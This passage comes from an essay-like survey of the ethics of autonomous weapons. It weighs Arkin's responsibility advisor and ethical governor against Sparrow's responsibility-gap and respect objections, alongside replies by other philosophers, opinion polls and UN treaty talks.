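### The one reported test

Arkin and colleagues report a single feasibility test of whether the software would advise users of all their obligations and prohibitions. An experimenter posed as a naive user, tried to log on and attempted to carry out a mission. The researchers report that the software gave all this advice in both scenarios they had prepared.

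One scenario was the cemetery, and the other came from video footage of an Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third, and someone then instructed the pilot to kill the wounded man. For an unmanned aircraft on a similar mission, the advisor displayed the operator's duties under the laws of war, including those concerning prisoners.

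The test showed that the software retrieved the right text, but it did not measure whether reading the text changes what people do. This matters a good deal in the Apache case, because the order came in the middle of the action. Arkin and colleagues said they were running further experiments on whether advised users kept to the laws of war better than unadvised ones. The journal and conference lists in Arkin's curriculum vitae, which run to April 2026, include no such study. The nearest entry is a 2017 evaluation of an ethical governor for a robot that mediates between patients and their caregivers.

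### Acceptance without control

Even if the advisor worked as intended, it would answer only part of Sparrow's argument. It would rule out some excuses. An operator who had accepted a rule to fire on any group of armed men in a certain valley couldn't claim to be surprised when the robot attacked a wedding where the guests carried rifles, because the advisor would have given the operator a chance to see the danger and refuse. The people who wrote the rule would also have to answer for it.

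The typed name is a much weaker basis for assigning responsibility if the rule was sound, the software had passed its tests and the robot mistook mourners for fighters in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that a person can be responsible for what a robot does without controlling it, if they consent to be. They propose that a person of very high rank, such as a president or general, should accept "blank check" responsibility for everything the robots do, as a condition of holding office. They compare this to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's actions even when the captain did nothing to cause them. They agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to assign responsibility to an officer who could not control the machine, but think it is fair if the officer freely accepts it. They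 admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, except that the person has agreed to it.

The proposal is attractive in practice because leaders who expect punishment for a massacre have a strong reason to make sure the weapons don't cause one. If nobody will sign, the weapons should not be deployed. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse using such robots, suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept these terms. They think the answers might be enough to stop development.

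Consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer, but it is less clear that it produces the kind of responsibility Sparrow wants. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, and can't complain, but the guarantor has not defaulted on anything. In the same way, a general who signs a blank check may owe the victims compensation, resignation or even time in prison without having done what the robot did. If the general took an unreasonable gamble, he or she is at fault with or without the signature. If the gamble was reasonable, a court would be punishing someone who did nothing wrong because they had agreed to be punished. Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility need not follow causation, and some victims' families might accept that. Their argument is still the best available defence of accepting responsibility without having control.

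The blank check argument does not quite defend Arkin's advisor, because it depends on free consent from someone powerful enough to refuse. In the prototype, the operator who types a name chooses from missions that a commander has already approved, and a soldier may face consequences for refusing. If the argument from consent works, the final signature should come from someone higher in the chain of command.

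Champagne and Tonkens say that Arkin's proposal "misses the point", because Sparrow was not worried about robots held to fixed rules. They are right, but Sparrow's dilemma would come up much less often if armies built only robots whose rules people can read.

### Sparrow's case against the governor and the monitor

In his 2016 article, Sparrow objects that Arkin's ethical governor treats ethics as a system of clear rules in a clear order of priority, whereas people's moral judgements depend heavily on context and philosophers still disagree about how to systematise them. More fundamentally, he argues that ethics is "a realm of meanings". Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, rights, legitimacy and justice, concepts he thinks computers will be unable to track for the foreseeable future.

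This requires more of the governor than Arkin does. He says robots do not need the full moral faculties of humans. They only have to follow the law better than soldiers do in narrow situations. A robot can avoid cemeteries, for example, without understanding why people bury their dead. Sparrow's objection is much stronger for proportionality. How many civilian deaths are proportionate depends on the military advantage, the other means available and what will happen if the attackers wait. An operator who accepts a rule requiring proportionate force is therefore agreeing in advance to whatever answer the software later calculates.

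Arkin has also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and intervene when it is about to do something wrong. Sparrow objects that waiting for a human gives up much of the military advantage of autonomy, which is also why he had expected human approval of attacks to erode. He adds that if a machine can't make ethical judgements reliably, nobody can trust it to recognise which of its judgements are doubtful.

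This last claim is too strong as a general rule. A junior doctor who can't diagnose a rare illness may still know when to call a specialist, and engineers can make a robot refer every uncertain identification to a human. But the operator may get no warning when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. A signature given beforehand is also least like an informed decision in these cases.

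### Systems that learn

Machine learning systems are known to make mistakes with high confidence. Arkin and colleagues limit learning only in the components that govern the robot's ethical conduct, not in its perception. A rule written in plain English may require the robot to fire on combatants in a given area, while a neural network trained on millions of images classifies people as combatants. The operator can read the rule but can't read the network in the same way, and most of the risk to the mourners comes from the network.

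Sparrow's 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon covers a robot like this. It includes any system so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He gives machine learning as the likely paradigm case, but also means to include complex robots that do not use it.

Language models extend the problem beyond perception. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examined how these models advise on military decisions, and found that they differ enough that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The models only gave advice, but if an army used one in a targeting system, Arkin's four levels would need a fifth, for whoever selected the model. That person would be accepting a pattern of behaviour seen in tests, because there would be no complete list of rules to check.

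*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of accountability. It argues that AI systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people under stress, and that these records give investigators the evidence to hold a commander to account. It also argues that the ethical problem lies in weapons whose effects commanders can't reasonably foresee. That seems right, and it means that records are of limited help when a weapon is unpredictable, though they may still show what the commander knew at the time.

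Arkin's recent work is about predicting how weapons will behave. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, was presented in August 2025 and funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring how well it complies with the law. In one example, an enemy convoy is parked between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. A commander who had seen such scores would know something about how often the weapon goes wrong, which is a better basis for accepting responsibility than reading rules that a learned component may not follow.

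The paper does not mention the responsibility advisor. It lists "responsibility" as one of five principles on which the weapon is scored. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. A commander could conclude from a high score that the weapon is probably safe to use, but the score would not determine who is responsible for the deaths if it isn't.

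### Who answers under current rules

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the laws of war. Arkin called the 2012 version tantamount to a "quasi-moratorium", though it allows such weapons if senior officials approve them. The directive assigns duties by role, but it does not require operators to accept each rule and sign for the mission. An officer who took appropriate care would have complied even if the weapon killed the wrong people, so the directive does not resolve Sparrow's hardest case.

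In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability can't pass to machines. This principle is close to Arkin's 2013 position, and neither identifies which human is responsible.

According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair of the convention's expert group has been revising a more detailed "rolling text" of possible elements of an agreement since 2024, and by September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on that basis. But the convention works by consensus, and its review conference in November 2026 did not agree to start negotiating a binding treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down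 outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported, and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

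## Whether killing by autonomous weapon disrespects those killed

Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons disrespects the people they kill, even if an army can name an officer responsible for each death. He makes this argument in a 2016 article, after assessing Arkin's case for the weapons, and thanks Arkin for commenting on drafts.

### Arkin's humanitarian case

Arkin starts from how badly human soldiers behave. He lists many reasons why war crimes persist, including heavy losses that make troops want revenge, inexperience, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. He blames these conditions more than the soldiers and doubts that people can be trained to cope with them.

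He supports this with a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's Office carried out in Iraq in 2006. Its Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

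The survey's results are bad, but they come from one country's forces in one war and mostly concern attitudes and rough treatment. They provide little evidence of how often soldiers kill civilians by mistake, which is the error a robot would be most likely to make, so they do not give a figure that robots would have to improve on.

Arkin expects robots to do better than human soldiers partly because they need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire until they are more certain of a target. They can also have better sensors, and they do not get angry or frightened. They can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this is thought to have happened. A robot working alongside soldiers might also report any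 crimes it observed.

The point about self-protection is the most persuasive because it does not require the robot to be cleverer than a soldier. A soldier at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, whereas an army can risk letting the car reach a robot. But the same is true of a remote-controlled robot, so the point is a reason to take soldiers out of danger, and it supports autonomy only where remote control is impractical.

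Arkin thinks armies might be morally required to use robots if robots turn out to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided munitions. He does not expect robots ever to be perfectly ethical. In a magazine article for computer scientists, Arkin (2015) again called for a moratorium while researchers find out whether the benefits are real, and said he was "not averse to a ban" if they are not.

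### Better than soldiers, or perfect

Sparrow thinks Arkin is persuasive about soldiers' conduct but has set the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants could not defend this by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three in similar circumstances. Sparrow suggests that the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is perfection. We can reasonably expect this of soldiers because it is within their power, even though they seldom achieve it. He argues that an army could justify fielding a machine it expects to break the rules only if nothing mattered except the total number of civilian deaths.

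Sparrow gave a starker example in a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs. Firebombing an enemy kindergarten might shorten a war and save lives overall, but an army still must not do it. This is a good objection to considering only the number of deaths, but Arkin is not proposing anything similar. The firebombing would use the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender, whereas civilians killed by Arkin's robots would die by mistake, and the army would have preferred them to live.

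One can also prefer the safer weapon without caring only about total harm. Simpson and Müller's test is based on what each civilian is owed, and requires that civilians face less risk from a force with robots than from an all-human one. And armies already send out human soldiers knowing that some will commit crimes.

Sparrow could reply that an army can at least demand perfect conduct from each soldier, while demanding anything of a machine makes no sense. The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves anticipate this in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016). They say the inability to make such demands seems to matter only if it leaves a responsibility gap. If they are right, Sparrow's higher standard depends on his earlier argument about responsibility, and the case for that standard is weakest for the simpler machines to which that argument does not apply. Civilians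 might also care more about their safety than about being entitled to expect better conduct from whoever shoots at them.

Some defenders of these weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. If civilians would choose robots for similar reasons, using robots might seem to respect their wishes. Sparrow calls this argument a red herring. The civilians may have done nothing to cause the war, and they are choosing between two threats to their lives, so their consent is nearly coerced.

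He is right that such a preference cannot justify the attack itself, but it still seems relevant to how an army should carry out an attack justified on other grounds. If an army is going to enter a valley either way, and the people who live there would rather it sent robots than troops, it would owe them an explanation if it refused. Sparrow himself finds it "unsettling" that critics of the weapons might ignore what these people say they want.

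### Submarines, aircraft and room clearing

Sparrow concedes most to Arkin about where armed forces might use the weapons. In a town, a robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and even then it could not assume that a man with a rifle was a fighter, since in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. But there are few civilians underwater, and tanks, warships and fighter aircraft mostly look different from civilian vehicles on radar and infrared. In these settings, Sparrow says, the claim that robots will never reliably tell military from civilian targets "simply looks false", and he allows that they might do it better than people.

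Armed forces also have strong reasons to want autonomy in these settings. To stay hidden, a submarine has to avoid transmitting, and air combat can require decisions within seconds. Remote control is therefore a poor substitute, which answers the earlier objection to Arkin's point about self-protection.

Sparrow still sees a problem in recognizing enemies who can no longer fight. A ship holed below the waterline may need its whole crew just to stay afloat, yet look the same on radar as a ship that is ready to attack. An unconscious soldier may look like one lying in ambush. Forces could carry beacons to signal surrender, but some people would be too badly hurt to switch them on. In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making these distinctions without human-level general intelligence. Jenkins and Purves were more optimistic at the time. They cited AlphaGo, the program that had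 just beaten a champion at the board game Go, as evidence that machines can outperform people without understanding what they are doing. Their general point has held up well, but judgements about a crippled ship are harder to score than a game of Go, which ends with a clear winner.

Arkin also wants narrow missions, but different ones. He recommends using the weapons alongside human soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, and not against insurgents. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Guarding a zone that civilians are forbidden to enter is close to what Sparrow has in mind, but clearing rooms is not, because civilians shelter in buildings and soldiers surrender in them. Sparrow thinks robots are unlikely to fight infantry in cities ethically for the foreseeable future, so his concession covers only part of what Arkin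 proposes.

### Nagel and the missing relationship

Sparrow thinks there is something wrong even with a robot that attacks only enemy warships and never makes a mistake. To explain what, he draws on *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

Nagel held that the rules about whom soldiers may attack come from a duty to treat even an enemy as a person, not from adding up good and bad results. Anything a soldier deliberately does to an enemy must express an attitude towards that person, not only a reaction to the circumstances, and the enemy must be able to see this. Killing can meet this condition. A soldier who shoots an enemy gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If the soldier instead shot the gunner's daughter to make him give up, the soldier would be using her to put pressure on her father.

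On this view, applying the principle of distinction means considering whether anything about the potential targets makes it permissible to attack them. Anyone who considers this has already accepted that these people might have a right to be left alone, and so has acknowledged their humanity. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody relates to the target in this way. Even if the software can distinguish combatants from civilians as well as any soldier could, in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies.

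Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it may be more accurate to say that the officer who launched it did the killing, using the robot as a tool. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine's victim is not even determined when the soldier lays it. If soldiers can respect their enemies while using these weapons, Sparrow cannot see why they could not do so while using a robot.

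Sparrow does not entirely abandon the first version. People also feel uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison may count against those weapons instead of excusing robots. He also notes that the more advocates praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its commander's intention. The robot might be an "artificial agent", with enough agency to come between the commander and the people it kills.

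But this takes Sparrow back to his earlier argument about responsibility, which he suspects depends on an understanding of autonomy "richer and more demanding" than the one he uses in 2016. Some of the weapons that laboratories were then designing would probably have no agency at all, and the first version of the respect argument does not apply to them.

Jenkins and Purves make a stronger version of the comparison with existing weapons, calling the supposed difference between them and robots "illusory". Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, describes a similar difficulty for everyone who wants to prohibit these weapons on grounds of dignity. They have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with human dignity. The absence of a human decision about each target does not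 meet these conditions, because mines share it.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that an army maintains respect for people as long as humans make the decision to kill, even if AI advises them. This fits Nagel's principle well if the human thinks about the people targeted. An officer who approves a long list of targets drawn up by software may think no more about the people on it than an officer who launches a robot.

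The first version has a further weakness. An avalanche kills people without any relationship to them, and nobody calls that disrespectful. If a robot has no attitudes, the disrespect must come from the people who chose to send it. The argument then depends on what their choice expresses, which is the subject of Sparrow's second version.

### Disrespect by convention

Nagel accepted that convention partly determines what counts as respectful treatment. Sparrow's main example is the mutilation of corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for them. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, and their views change, but the duty to treat the enemy's dead with respect seems much more stable.

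Sparrow thinks people already regard sending a robot to kill someone in a similar way, as treating that person "like vermin". He made the same comparison in 2007, when he was worried about killings for which nobody took responsibility. Here it applies even if the commander takes full responsibility, and even if a helicopter crew might have killed the victim with the same missile. If the commander kills by means of the robot, the robot is part of the weapon and may be an illegitimate weapon even if the missile is not.

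Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, and that states should ban them by treaty. He admits that it is somewhat odd to use a treaty to put a weapon in a category that is supposed to exist independently of law. But people argued for a long time about chemical weapons before most came to see them as evil in themselves. He also sees no need to wait and see how the robots perform, as Arkin recommends, because his objection is to using them at all.

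Jenkins and Purves reply that sending robots on a mission is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and robots would kill fewer civilians. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow grants that only the most hardline opponents of weighing consequences would rule out a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He suggests that if a weapon is evil in itself, using it is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". This is more plausible than an absolute prohibition, but a tragic choice can be the right one, so calling the weapon evil in itself no longer settles whether an army may use it.

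Arkin has apparently not published a reply to the respect argument. His 2013 and 2015 articles predate it but suggest he would give little weight to public revulsion. In 2013 he urged policymakers not to give in to fears that Hollywood and science fiction had encouraged.

### What the polls measure

Sparrow's evidence for the convention is a survey of 1,000 Americans that the political scientist Charli Carpenter published in 2013. It found that 55 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and 39 per cent of all respondents opposed them strongly. Sparrow says the most plausible explanation is that most people feel killing by autonomous weapon would express profound disrespect for human life.

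That goes well beyond the figures, since someone might oppose the weapons because they could malfunction, or because they make wars easier to start. Carpenter did collect opponents' reasons in their own words, and Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, published a preliminary attempt to sort them into categories. According to the same post, a survey of Americans could not show what the rest of the world thinks. That limit also matters legally, because campaigners for a ban appeal to the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience".

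A later Ipsos poll comes closer to the evidence Sparrow needs. It covered 28 countries and was published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. After being told what the weapons were, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use in war. Of those, 66 per cent, or about two-fifths of everyone polled, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". This shows that a moral objection is common, but people could just as easily have chosen this reason out of concern about responsibility as about respect.

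Opinion also depends on how researchers present the weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rises when people hear that the weapons are more necessary. He summed this up in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) as "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". This is awkward for Sparrow, because governments that want such weapons will call them necessary. But it does not refute him, since people can support something they think is disrespectful when they believe they have no alternative. To test his claim, pollsters would have to ask what attitude sending a robot expresses toward the people it is sent to kill, and ask the same about a cruise missile.

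They would also have to ask the people being attacked, because Nagel's principle requires that those people be able to recognise the attitude behind the attack. Their conventions should therefore matter at least as much as those of the army's own public.

Sparrow accepts that the convention could disappear. He writes that if the campaign for a ban fails and robots become a familiar part of war, people may lose their revulsion, as they did with submarines, and the argument "will eventually lapse". He sees this as a reason to secure a ban while the revulsion lasts, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that the wrong lies in the weapons themselves.

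### How much a convention can weigh

Jenkins and Purves agree that public aversion counts against a technology, but they do not think it should decide the matter, because many things influence public opinion besides good moral reasons. This seems right, although a convention can deserve respect without having a good reason behind it. If an enemy's religion forbids cremation, an army should bury the enemy's dead, whatever its officers think of the religion. But if burning the bodies were the only way to stop an epidemic in a nearby village, the army should burn them. It owes the villagers respect too, and would not be respecting them if it let them die to avoid giving offence.

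Arkin can make the same argument about civilians whom robots would save, and its strength depends on the setting. In a city, a robot that was more careful than soldiers could save many civilians, and a convention would be a weak reason to let them die. But Sparrow doubts that robots can tell civilians from combatants in cities. Underwater, where he thinks they probably can, there are few civilians to save. The lives at stake there are mostly those of the military's own crews, so Sparrow's objection has less to outweigh.

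Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom are critics of Sparrow, have since tried to explain the objection without relying on public opinion. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a human life. On their account, a commander who sends a robot breaks this "martial contract" and so disrespects the soldiers it targets. This would explain why robots might wrong soldiers in particular, and the objection would still hold if the public got used to robots. But soldiers have not explicitly agreed to such a contract, and it is not obvious why it would allow commanders to use mines, which cannot understand the value of a human life either.
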